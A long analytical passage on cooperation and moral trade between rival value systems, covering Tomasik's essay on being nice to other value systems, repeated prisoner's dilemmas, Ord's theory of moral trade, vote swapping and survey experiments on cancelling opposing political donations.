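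Most supporters of cooperation don't share the suffering reducers' worry about colonisation and would count a larger population in space as one of the benefits of peace, so wide support for cooperation doesn't settle whether suffering reducers should promote it. Wiser and more capable descendants would also need to care about suffering. The shelters show how a general improvement can strengthen a project that suffering reducers oppose, and space colonisation could be a much larger exception of the same sort.

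The case for cooperation therefore depends on how much more humane it would make the future. If peace raised the chance of colonisation from 50% to 55%, it would have to reduce the suffering in a colonised future by about 9% to keep expected suffering from rising, because 0.55 × 0.91 is about 0.50. The reduction of 1 in 1,000 in Tomasik's estimate would be far too small, although he chose it to be conservative. But compromise might prevent more than half the suffering if the worst kinds are easy to avoid. It would then be worth promoting even if it raised the chance of colonisation from 50% to 100%.

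## January 2014: reasons to help value systems one does not share

*Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, an essay Tomasik wrote in January 2014, discusses how a group should treat its rivals from day to day. The essay, now on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, recommends helping another value system when you can help it a lot while giving up little. It also recommends forgoing a small benefit when taking it would seriously harm what others care about. The rule applies more strongly to more powerful value systems, and it stops applying if a system's supporters defect against you.

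Tomasik meant the rule for people who don't care at all about the other side's values, so he had to show that being nice would serve their own values. Some of his examples may come from later revisions.

### The Emacs and Vi booths

To avoid naming real groups, Tomasik imagined a university fair for altruists where one club promotes Emacs and another promotes Vi, a rival text editor. Each club thinks the other's editor harms the world, and counts each of its own email sign-ups as 1 point and each of its rival's as a loss of half a point.

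An hour spent on publicity, tables and refreshments for the whole fair brings each club 10 sign-ups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and its rival none. The Emacs club therefore gains 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 points from an hour of general help and 15 from an hour on its own booth, so the booth is better by 10 points whatever the Vi club does.

The Vi club faces the same choice. If both clubs help with the fair, each gets 10 sign-ups from its own work and 10 from its rival's, and scores 20 − ½ × 20 = 10. If both work on their booths, each scores 15 − ½ × 15 = 7.5. If only the Vi club helps, the Emacs club gets 25 sign-ups and scores 25 − ½ × 10 = 20, while the Vi club gets 10 and scores 10 − ½ × 25 = −2.5. The table lists the Emacs club's score first.

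| | Vi helps with the fair | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps with the fair** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both clubs choose the more effective use of an hour, and both end up with 7.5 when they could have had 10. They would face the same problem even if they didn't dislike each other, because each would get 15 sign-ups instead of 20.

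Tomasik did not object to cost-effectiveness as such. If one programme for handing out bed nets saves twice as many lives per dollar as another, a donor should choose it, because nets and mosquitoes don't react to the donor's policy, whereas other people do. *Doing good together*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes Tomasik's rule and calls the mistake of ignoring other people's reactions "single-player" thinking. Suppose a donor is considering whether to fill a research institute's $100,000 funding gap. If she doesn't, other donors may, and if she does, they can spend their money elsewhere. If she treats everyone else's giving as fixed, she will overlook this and think that the gap stays open unless she fills it.

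*Effective altruism and free riding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that altruists usually make this mistake when dealing with people outside their own movement. In its main example, a utilitarian and an environmentalist have $1,000 each. Both value work on climate change, but each has a favourite cause that seems 50% better and that the other doesn't care about. If a dollar for climate work is worth 1 point to both, giving separately produces 1,500 points for each donor, and pooling everything for climate work produces 2,000, a third more. With a third donor of the same kind, pooling would produce 3,000 points, double what each gets from giving separately. (The post puts that gain at 50%, which looks like a slip.)

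A commenter pointed out how much this depends on the numbers. If each donor thought their favourite cause was 10 times as good as climate work, giving separately would be worth 10,000 points and pooling only 2,000. The reply was that some deal still helps both donors if every cause has diminishing returns and both donors see some value in all of them, though the gain may be small. People who think their own cause is vastly more important than anyone else's, as many suffering reducers do, can therefore expect less from this sort of cooperation than the fair suggests.

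### If the fair comes round again

Tomasik asked, but did not answer, how the Vi club would react next year if the Emacs club neglected the general work this year. His payoffs can be used to calculate when the Emacs club would do better by cooperating. Suppose the Vi club helps every year until the Emacs club fails to, and then never helps again. Let *w* be the chance that each fair is followed by another. Steady cooperation earns the Emacs club 10/(1 − *w*). Defection earns it 20 once and 7.5 at every later fair, or 20 + 7.5*w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is at least 0.8, or an average of at least five fairs.

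If neither club minded the other's success, the payoffs would be the sign-ups. Cooperation would be worthwhile once 20/(1 − *w*) was at least 25 + 15*w*/(1 − *w*), which happens when *w* reaches 0.5, an average of two fairs. Dislike raises this threshold because it makes defection more tempting and reduces the gain from working together. If each club counted a rival's sign-up as a full point lost, mutual help and mutual neglect would both be worth 0, and no number of fairs would make cooperation worthwhile.

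The figure of 0.8 also holds only if the Emacs club knows the Vi club will return its help. If the Emacs club thinks there is an even chance that the Vi club will never help, the threshold rises to 8/9, or an average of nine fairs. Game theorists call a cooperative strategy that passes this stricter test risk-dominant.

Real people don't always cooperate even then. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had volunteers play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation declined with experience when it could not be an equilibrium. When it could be, it did not always grow, even if it was also risk dominant. The volunteers did learn to cooperate when the rewards and the chance of further rounds were high enough. In a survey of such experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) also found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium.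 So Tomasik was right that repetition helps, but a group that barely passes the threshold shouldn't count on its rival's cooperation.

### Eight reasons

Repetition is the first of eight reasons in the essay that are Tomasik's own. He called them "several weak arguments" and relied on their combined weight. (A ninth, superrationality, is the part that Oesterheld wrote.)

The argument from repetition works less well for value systems than for two clubs that will meet again. In the discussion of free riding, one commenter asked who an altruist would be cooperating with by donating to climate work. Cooperation would require somebody who notices the donation, responds to it and might return the favour, and the commenter doubted that the climate movement was coherent enough to decide to help effective altruists with their goals. The same doubt applies to helping "environmentalism" or "Christianity",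 but much less to helping a particular organisation or a colleague.

Differences in power cause another difficulty. Tomasik advised helping powerful value systems most, which makes sense because their supporters can give the most in return, but those supporters also least need a small movement's favours. 80,000 Hours notes that people will keep passing favours around a group only if each expects to get out more than they put in, and suggests that this may be why members of professional networks tend to have similar influence.

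Emotions partly make up for the weaknesses of calculated reciprocity. Tomasik observed that people feel grateful and indebted to those who have helped them, even when they have nothing further to gain, so one can usually trust them to return a favour. *Predictable and predictive emotions* cites experiments in which strangers came to trust each other although they would interact only once. One explanation is that our ancestors could seldom be sure they would never meet somebody again, so evolution favoured people who cooperated anyway. But gratitude is a feeling between individuals, so it may survive a change of policy at the organisation where the grateful person works, or the organisation may lose it when that person leaves.

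A good reputation extends the benefits of helping to people who weren't involved. Tomasik asked whether you wouldn't rather hear others describe you as fair-minded and charitable towards many value systems. But help that takes little effort may not earn much of a reputation. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes a model in which people contribute to a joint project because it shows observers that they will repay trust later. The contributor's sacrifice is what matters, and the result is the same even if the project benefits nobody. If reputations work this way, a favour that obviously took five minutes gives observers little evidence about whether you would make a real sacrifice, however much good it did. It may still show that you pay attention to what others want.

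Reputation matters more for members of a movement, because outsiders judge the whole movement by them. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argue in *Considering Considerateness* that a member's behaviour affects her standing within the community, trust among its members, the community's standing with outsiders, and trust in society at large. A selfish person would care only about her own standing. They add that effective altruists need to be especially careful because many people already see consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, as callous rule-breakers.

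Tomasik's fourth reason is common sense. Kindergartens and children's books teach people to help others when it's easy, and he took the wide appeal of this advice as evidence for it. The advice doesn't specify how far to go. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the amount of considerateness that does the most good were exactly what common sense requires, and they guess that altruists should be considerably more considerate than that.

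Tomasik also hoped that each cooperative act would strengthen a general norm of cooperation. He quoted research on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many formerly reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s as staying non-nuclear became the mark of a good international citizen. He hoped, similarly, that everyday tolerance between groups contributes to peace between countries. He conceded that one person's contribution to peace is minuscule, but relied on the size of the stakes to justify it, as he had in his estimate. A club that helps with the tables at a fair probably does affect what people expect of clubs at that university, but any effect on relations between nuclear powers is too small and indirect for anyone to know whether it is good or bad.

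His last two reasons don't require anybody to respond. One is that a utilitarian who wants people's preferences satisfied has some reason to respect preferences she disagrees with. Tomasik thought this was probably not enough to make anyone nice, because animals and future generations greatly outnumber the people alive today. The other is moral uncertainty, the chance that your own values are mistaken, which also came up in his essay on ways to promote compromise. With different genes and a different upbringing you would have held other people's views, and you may yet come to hold them. He said this added a bit of force to a case that could stand without it.

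Suffering reducers have a more specific reason, which Magnus Vinding set out for the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020. Some of the worst possible futures involve someone causing suffering out of hatred or revenge. If altruists are needlessly provocative, their values may become the target, and few others care enough about those values to protect them. The same vulnerability makes suffering reducers easy targets for threats. The risk of provoking others is a stronger reason to avoid hostility than to do favours, since a group can stay out of quarrels without helping anyone.

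### Cheating in secret

According to Tomasik, five of the reasons, including the strongest, depend on other people seeing what you do: repetition, emotions, reputation, norms and global cooperation. Common sense, utilitarianism and moral uncertainty still apply when nobody is watching, but he didn't think they were strong reasons. He therefore asked whether you may trash other value systems in private, as long as no one finds out.

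He answered no, chiefly because you might get caught even if you expect not to. The fair example shows the limits of this argument. Suppose that after each fair there is a 90% chance of another, and that the Emacs club can gain 10 points this year by working on its booth while pretending to help with the publicity. If the Vi club finds out and stops helping for good, the Emacs club loses 2.5 points at each later fair. There will be nine later fairs on average, so it loses 22.5 points. Cheating is therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of discovery is below 44%. If the chance is only 5%, the club would have to lose 200 points when discovered to be deterred, far more than the 22.5 it would lose without the Vi club's help.

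Paul Christiano, whose writing had influenced Tomasik's earlier essay on compromise, offered a reason to expect damage on that scale. *Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016) proposes choosing actions by their consequences while pretending that everyone will learn you are the kind of person who makes that choice. He argued that people would react about ten times as strongly to someone who had a 5% chance of getting caught as to someone who had a 50% chance. Anyone trying to deter hidden misconduct has to increase the penalty to make up for the cases they miss. They also see fewer such cases, so they learn more from each one. And people tend to regard cheating when it seemed safe as especially revealing of someone's character.

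If the reaction is ten times as strong, the expected damage is the same at a 5% chance of discovery as at 50%, and the cheat gains nothing from secrecy. A reaction that strong is plausible for a charity that misuses donations, because a scandal would reach every donor. It's less plausible for a minor lapse that only one rival would care about. Christiano accepted that the argument fails when discovery is truly impossible, but thought such cases were very rare.

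Tomasik returned to the risk of exposure in *Why honesty is a good policy*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. As a boy he secretly played a new video game that his sister wanted to play first, got further than she had, and told her she must have finished that part herself. She realized at once that he was lying. He argued that altruists have more to lose than he did, because a dishonest campaigner can discredit a whole cause. They may also be wrong about the policy they are lying for, in which case other people's opposition is a useful safeguard. Since many religious and ethical traditions value honesty for its own sake, telling the truth is also a concession to other value systems, and their supporters may make concessions in return.

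His other answer to the question about secrecy was that it's best to become someone who actually wants to help, which he admitted might involve "a little bit of faith". He supported this by asking why ideas like karma and the Golden Rule would be so widespread if they were bad policies. But lying is widespread too, an objection he raised in the honesty essay and conceded he couldn't fully answer. The popularity of a rule therefore can't show that following it in private benefits the person who does so.

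A better argument for sincerity draws on an example in *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022), in which readers choose between two surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never kill a patient for organs because he finds murder abhorrent, while Bob would never do it because the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would presumably choose Andrew, since Bob might kill a patient if he believed, rightly or wrongly, that there was no risk. Someone who is nice to other value systems only because she might get caught doing otherwise resembles Bob, and has reason to become more like Andrew.

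When a commenter asked why Bob shouldn't just pretend to be Andrew, the answer was that other people can partly read our motives. Tomasik meant the same thing when he warned that deception "might show through". The evidence for this is mixed. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser, 2022) reviewed research on how well people predict who will cooperate. People judge quite accurately from past behaviour, and one experiment found that they could predict choices in a prisoner's dilemma after a short conversation that didn't mention the game. They judge much less accurately from personal characteristics. For example, they trust people who express firm moral rules more than people who weigh consequences, although the former aren't necessarily more cooperative. Bob could apparently gain some trust just by talking like Andrew, but he'd find it harder to fake a long record of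 cooperation.

Tomasik's rule is awkward here because following it means checking that you would give up little by helping. Engeler and Raihani (2024) ran online experiments in which players could check how much they would give up by helping somebody before deciding whether to help. Players who helped without checking proved more trustworthy in a later game with money. It was less clear whether observers trusted them more. If observers do, a group might do better to make helping a habit instead of calculating each favour, at least for small favours.

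### When niceness fails

For Tomasik, being nice didn't mean putting up with exploitation. His example of failure was Barack Obama, who as president repeatedly tried to compromise with Republicans and, in Tomasik's view, got nothing for his concessions. Tomasik concluded that a side in that position has to go on the offensive. He gave no details of the negotiations, so the example illustrates his view more than it supports it. But electoral rivals come close to the case in which each club counts the other's gain as a full loss, where repetition can't sustain cooperation.

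He added that people with a popular position often do better by standing firm than by making concessions to a noisy minority. This advice works against his own movement, because suffering reducers are a small minority and a majority that followed it would ignore them. His larger argument depends on the majority granting them safeguards that it would hardly miss. The advice and the argument are compatible if the minority offers something in return instead of merely complaining, but then it is proposing a trade and not just being nice.

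People seem to need little encouragement to stop helping those who defect. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* reports experiments in which participants said what they expected their partner to do. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the more altruistic participants cooperated despite expecting defection in only 2.8% of their decisions, and the less altruistic in 1.5%. The figure stayed below 6% in repeated games. The greater danger is that groups expect defection where none would have occurred. Tomasik warned that such predictions can be self-fulfilling, and advised trying a cooperative gesture first.

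It is also hard to tell whether the other side has defected. A favour from a business partner is easy to see, but when a government or large organisation changes its policy, the effects are diffuse, and it might have made the change anyway. Tomasik noted that for small matters, the effort of negotiating and checking may exceed the benefit of cooperating. With many parties, one group's good example may have no effect.

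Later writers have been more cautious about punishment than about help. 80,000 Hours suggests forgiving a first minor offence, then withholding help for one month after the second, two months after the third and four after the fourth, but excluding people immediately for some serious offences. It warns that rumours can grow as people repeat one another's bad impressions. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt would withdraw friendliness and cooperation from someone who behaves badly, and say openly why, but would always remain honest with them, because everyone else relies on that honesty too. In 2016 Christiano was willing to retaliate, even with no direct benefit to himself, against people who had wronged him because they thought they could get away with it. Six years later he was mostly unwilling to do this unless they had agreed to a penalty beforehand, for example by paying a deposit.

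### How cheap the help has to be

Tomasik didn't claim to know how nice people should be. If everyone could make fully enforceable bargains and transfer value freely, people should help whenever the benefit to the other side, *B*, exceeds their own loss, *C*, because the other side could make up the loss and share the surplus. In reality, some people cheat, some don't notice the favour, and some may assume that the helper shares their values and so feel they owe nothing. He thought the right balance depended on the norms and means of enforcement in each situation, and suggested looking at real examples.

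His terms can be used to calculate how reliable repayment must be for helping to break even. If the other side, when it does repay, returns *C* plus half the surplus, a total of (*B* + *C*)/2, the break-even chance of repayment is 2*C*/(*B* + *C*).

80,000 Hours gives an example of helping others at very little sacrifice. You can choose between an option that you value at 10 and others value at 30, and one that you value at 11 and others value at 10. If you choose the first, you lose 1 and they gain 20. If the units are comparable, you can expect to benefit overall as long as the chance that they return the favor is above 2/21, or about 10%. The charity recommends choosing the first option without negotiating, partly to earn goodwill and partly because the others' enthusiasm is evidence that you have underrated it.

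In Tomasik's main example, the fair, the helper's loss is by contrast large relative to the benefit. The Emacs club loses 10 points by helping and the Vi club gains 12.5, so the chance of repayment would have to be at least 20/22.5, or 89%. The example explains why rivals can do better by cooperating, but a club that followed Tomasik's rule literally could reasonably decline to help with the tables. The rule is easiest to defend where the benefit is many times the helper's loss, and there it requires neither a long series of encounters nor much trust.

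Even help that takes little effort can have bad side effects. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt point out that if you are always helpful about trivial matters, people will keep asking you about trivial matters, and that satisfying unreasonable preferences may encourage people to develop more of them. A group that yields whenever others say they care deeply would give them a reason to exaggerate. Vinding notes that people may cooperate too much because they want to conform or fear confrontation, and too little because they want to look loyal to their own side.

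The answer also depends on how long a group expects to be around. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt compare considerateness to an investment, which is worth less to people who need results within a few years. Suffering reducers who care mainly about the distant future can usually wait for the benefits of goodwill, unless they think a race for AGI will soon end the repeated game.

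## 2015: moral trade in academic philosophy, and whether people will do it

If compromise is as beneficial as Tomasik thought, it is strange that political campaigners, such as supporters of gun control and gun rights, spend large sums opposing each other when much of the effect cancels out. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik wondered why nobody had acted on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2008 suggestion that opposing charities cancel some of their spending and fund a shared cause instead. He had heard of couples who both stayed at home on election day because their votes would cancel, but not of any organisation that did the same with donations.

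He listed five possible reasons. Society might not have got round to it. Each side may overrate what its own campaigners achieve per dollar, or want to seem confident about it. One side may really be less effective and not want to admit this by accepting a worse rate than one for one. The two sides' work may not cancel exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for example, serves patients as well as lobbying for abortion rights. And people may give to political causes partly to show which side they are on, as a LessWrong commenter had suggested, in which case cancelling the donation would defeat that purpose.

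### Victoria and Paul

Ord (2015) developed his suggestion into a theory in *Moral Trade*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ethics*. He defined moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but he would find it only slightly inconvenient to give up meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and that she will give 1% of her income to poverty charities, which is several hundred dollars more than the roughly $100 a year she used to give them. Paul thinks the extra money is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria has roughly doubled her effect on animal suffering. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

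Ord called a moral trade pure if both parties think the result is morally better, and mixed otherwise. If Victoria pays somebody to stop eating meat and that person only wants the money, the trade is mixed. Two charities that swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade, even if their directors disagree about ethics, because the swap depends on differences in their needs rather than their values.

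Ord also described two people who spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would achieve more by working together, but each thinks the other's project is not quite important enough to join. Suppose each of them scores an afternoon alone at 10, an afternoon with help on their own project at 30, and an afternoon helping the other at 8. Neither will volunteer to help, but if they toss a coin to choose the project, each has an expected score of 19. If they meet every week, they can take turns.

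Ord thought consequentialists should find moral trade natural, because most of them care about results and not about who brings them about. He also argued for it to followers of Aristotle, who held that people become virtuous by practising virtuous acts. On that view, Paul might start to feel compassion for animals after a few years without meat. But the best trading partner may be somebody who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong, because under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake.

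### What the theory does to Tomasik's explanations

Ord gave another example of donations that cancel each other out. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun control. They agree to give both sums to the anti-poverty charity Oxfam instead. The deal would still work if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, because he could redirect $1,000 and give the other $9,000 to the gun-control charity.

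The deal would also work if both donors were overconfident. If each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each will see the two donations together as worth $500 to their own campaign. They should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in the campaign. Someone who thinks the opponents waste every cent will see the two donations as worth $1,000 to the campaign, and should still accept if a dollar does more than half as much good at Oxfam. So overconfidence alone can't explain why such deals are rare. People who refuse must also think the shared cause is much less valuable than the campaign, or have some other reason.

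A real difference in effectiveness need not prevent a deal either. Ord imagined a website where a donor could offer, for instance, to cancel each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the other side. Software would match the offers as a stock exchange does. Individual donors would set the rates, so no charity would have to admit that its campaigns were less effective.

### Trust

Ord thought the main practical obstacle was lack of trust, and he distinguished two kinds of trust. One is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is keeping the deal. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but they can check on each other every year and end the deal if either has cheated, which makes it a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They could also each leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if they're caught cheating. If eating meat in secret is worth $300 to Paul and Victoria has a 10%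 chance of catching him, a deposit of more than $3,000 should deter him.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing without the trade, and it is harder to establish. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, and he may not know whether he would have. Suppose Victoria values a year without meat for Paul at $1,000, and she gives an extra $400 in return. She gains only if there is more than a 40% chance that he would otherwise have kept eating meat. Ord expected this problem to be smallest in short deals between friends, or between people of known character, who can believe each other's honest judgement. But friends also tend to want what the other wants, so a friend is more likely than a stranger to have done the same thing for nothing.

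People also have a reason to misrepresent themselves. A man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that somebody will pay him to stop, which is a mild form of threat. Ord thought such behaviour could destroy much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas but was unlikely to make it harmful, because people who believed their offers made things worse would stop making them. That doesn't seem to follow, because each buyer may gain from her own deal even if the expectation of such deals leads more people to eat meat, so no single buyer has a reason to stop.

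### Two kinds of bargain

Ord and Tomasik both looked for agreements that leave each party better off than it would be without one, but they differed about what happens if there is no agreement. In Tomasik's model, the rivals fight for control of the future, so a group with no chance of winning has nothing to offer. In Ord's examples, the parties carry on as before. Paul controls his own diet and Victoria controls her own income, so each has something to offer even with no chance of defeating the other. A small movement can therefore win concessions from people who could easily outvote it, if it has something they want.

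Ord's deals are also easier to enforce. If Paul cheats, Victoria loses a few hundred dollars and stops paying, whereas nobody could punish a faction that had already taken over the light cone. But Ord's deals are much smaller, and he doubted that the gains from moral trade could ever match those from ordinary trade. Private deals about meat and donations, however many there were, would not settle who controls the first AGI. They can still provide evidence on whether people with conflicting values will make a deal when both would gain, as Tomasik's argument assumes.

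### Swapped votes and cancelled donations

Politicians routinely make such deals. An independent senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in exchange for the one policy she cares about most.

Voters have tried moral trade too. In the 2000 American presidential election, some voters in safe states preferred the Democrat Al Gore to Ralph Nader, while some in closely contested states preferred Nader to Gore. Both groups preferred either man to George W. Bush. If two such voters swapped, Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader still got a vote towards the 5% share that would secure him federal money in the next election. Thousands of people looked for partners on sites like Nader Trader and VotePair in 2000 and 2004. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects honest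 swaps that involve no money.

These voters were willing to trust strangers whose ballots they could not check. But they were close to allies, since they had a common opponent, so their example is weak evidence that people who regard each other as enemies would do the same.

Repledge came closer to Ord's 2008 suggestion. Eric Zolt, a tax law professor, set up the website before the 2012 presidential election. A year later, Tomasik wrote that he knew of no such organisation. Repledge's donors would pledge money to the Democrats or the Republicans and name a charity. If Democrats had pledged $700,000 and Republicans $500,000, the site would have sent $1 million to the charities and the remaining $200,000 to the Democrats.

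The site closed without cancelling any donations. Ord presumed that it closed because of legal uncertainty, as the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 over Zolt's questions. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, writes instead that the commission eventually approved the plan, but Zolt lacked the roughly $2 million the site needed, mostly for handling credit cards. In either case, donors never had the chance to take part, so the failure isn't evidence that they would have refused.

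Plenty of people have also had the idea. Someone proposed it on LessWrong in 2010, and the EA Forum's *Moral trade* page lists a 2020 post by Eric Neyman called *Getting money out of politics and into charity*. These proposals make Tomasik's suggestion that society just hasn't got round to it less convincing.

Mixed trades have done better. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia created protected areas in the Amazon. According to Pelc, more than 140 similar swaps have followed.

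### When money makes things worse

Bolivia was willing to protect its forest in exchange for debt relief. Some people would be insulted by a similar offer because it puts a price on something they hold sacred. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one set of deals shown to students, the basic version gave Palestinians a state in 99% of the West Bank and Gaza if they recognised the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel. The second version added a payment from Israel of $1 billion a year for ten years. In the third, Israel paid nothing but recognised the Palestinians' right to a state and apologised for the wrongs done to them.

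All the participants opposed compromise, but some would have considered it for a large enough benefit, and the money reduced their hostility. Others, including 46% of the settlers and 54% of the students, ruled it out whatever the benefit. The money made these people angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions from the other side had the opposite effect. They halved the odds that students in this group would express intense anger and disgust, and reduced the odds of intense support for violence among settlers in this group by three-quarters. The concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater expected benefits probably don't explain the change.

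The deals were imaginary, and Ginges and colleagues often tested for an effect only in the direction they predicted, which makes a significant result easier to get. But leaders in the conflict talked in similar terms. In 2006 a Hamas spokesman said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, they could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

The effect was narrower in Iran, whose nuclear programme Tomasik had mentioned. *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,418 Iranians about a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up nuclear energy. Only 14% thought Iran should refuse however great the benefits. When the deal also included $40 billion for Iran, or a threat of sanctions if it refused, this group approved of it less and expected more public anger. Neither addition made a difference to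 the other respondents. In a separate sample of 579 people, 13% felt the same way about nuclear weapons, but neither money nor threats hardened their views. So people who say that no benefit would be enough don't always react badly to an offer.

If suffering reducers offered a deep ecologist money for a forest, the offer could therefore backfire. They might do better to acknowledge publicly that the ecologists' concerns are legitimate, or to give up something they themselves hold sacred. Ord suggested a virtual currency that people could exchange only for moral services, partly to avoid unease about mixing sacred things with money.

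### Helping the other side

Many people also dislike helping their opponents, even when the alternative is worse for their own cause. In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, Gershon and Fridman (2022) told 1,190 people in the United States and Britain that the researchers would donate to organisations on both sides of disputes over abortion, guns or party politics. Some participants had to choose between adding $1 to the opponents' donation and taking $1 from their own side's. They took it from their own side about three-quarters of the time, although participants generally thought their own side used money more effectively.

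In another experiment on abortion, participants were willing, on average, to take $3.85 from their own side to avoid giving the other side $1. The median was $1.50, but 28% gave up their side's entire $10 donation. The researchers carried out some of the choices at random, so participants' decisions could affect real donations.

These results are discouraging for deals in which each side funds something the other wants, but less so for cancelled donations, because Rebecca and Christopher only withhold money from their own campaigns. Gershon and Fridman think people are protecting their identity as members of a group, which supports the suggestion that political donations are partly a way of showing loyalty. Consistent with this, the share of participants who chose to help the opponents rose from 39% to 58% when the researchers changed what they believed about their own side's norms.

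The aversion may also be weaker between individuals. In *Reply to Kasper et al* (2023), the same researchers, Fridman and Gershon, accepted another team's finding that people would rather benefit an individual opponent than harm an individual on their own side. Victoria and Paul may therefore find it easier to make a deal than two campaigning organisations would.

### Asking 4,300 Americans

In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments that directly tested whether people would agree to cancel out opposing donations. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who was about to give $100 to the opposite one. A friend suggests that both give the money instead to a charity, which the participant had chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental organisation. When the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, 86.2%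 agreed to the deal, compared with 73% when they were the two sides of the abortion debate.

Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive. The second survey ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign, and included only Democrats and Republicans (2,139 people). The money would go to public parks, a cause unlikely to excite many people, but 83% still agreed to the deal.

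In the first survey, participants also chose their main reason for doubt:

| Main concern | Party politics | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| People shouldn't make deals over moral or political beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

Distrust was the most common single worry on both issues, but on abortion the two objections based on principle together made up 29% of answers, more than distrust. Only about one person in eight chose overconfidence, the reason Tomasik had suspected.

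Pelc's model of the deal helps explain why trust matters, especially to committed partisans. Suppose two opposing partisans each have $100 to donate, and one of them values each dollar for her own party at 1, each dollar for the opponents at −1, and each dollar for parks at 0.4. If both fund their parties, the donations cancel and she scores 0. If both fund parks, she scores 80. If she keeps the deal and her opponent cheats, she scores −60, and if she cheats and her opponent doesn't, she scores 140. The deal is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and keeping it is better for her than having no deal only if her opponent is more than 43% likely to keep it. If she cares three times as much about money for the parties, a deal that both keep is still worth 80 to her, but her opponent must be more than 76% likely to keep it.

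This fits the second survey, in which 78% of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88% of moderates. People accepted at almost the same rate whether the survey described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed.

Half the participants in the first survey read a short explanation of how members of Congress trade votes, which should have made the deal seem normal. To Pelc's surprise, it made them less willing to accept. Tomasik had pointed to bargaining among legislators as evidence that compromise works, but citing it may be a poor way to promote the idea. Tomasik also hoped that contact between opponents would make them more tolerant. In the second survey, participants who had just "completed" a deal were slightly warmer towards the other party, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

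The high rates of agreement probably overstate how many people would really trade. Nobody gave up any money. More importantly, participants could not choose to give to the charity regardless of what Taylor did. Many of them might prefer a children's hospital to any political party, so agreeing would require no sacrifice. The survey therefore has Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. Strong partisans, the people most likely to donate to a party in real life, were less willing to trade. The paper is also an early draft, and its introduction overstates its results. It reports that people who judge actions by their consequences are significantly more open to moral trade, but the association was weak in the first survey and absent in the second.

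Pelc also expects political polarisation to make such deals harder to find. Cancelling donations requires a cause that both sides value, and shared causes become rarer as more issues divide people along party lines.

### Trade and the long-run future

Ten years after Ord's article, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse applied moral trade to the distant future that had concerned Tomasik, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They consider how humanity might reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could have, and assume that few possible futures are that good. They doubt that most people will agree on the correct moral view, even with advice from superintelligent AI, because people with slightly different starting points may reach very different views after long reflection. They find it more promising that some people will reach the correct view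 and trade with everyone else.

A rich collector can acquire most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar without owning much of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, suppose most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

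Other groups could share the same resources. Suppose one group values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each controls half of all resources. If each uses its half separately, it gets 50% of what it would get by controlling everything. If they instead use all the resources to create beings that are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these beings 90% as good as its own ideal, both get 90%.

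MacAskill and Moorhouse also revive the bargain that mattered most to FRI. Most people may care little about the welfare of digital minds, but if improving it takes few resources, a minority that does care can offer them something in return for doing so. They suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and find deals that humans would miss. That would largely solve Ord's problem of factual trust, but counterfactual trust would remain difficult, because even an unbreakable contract can't show what people would have done without it.

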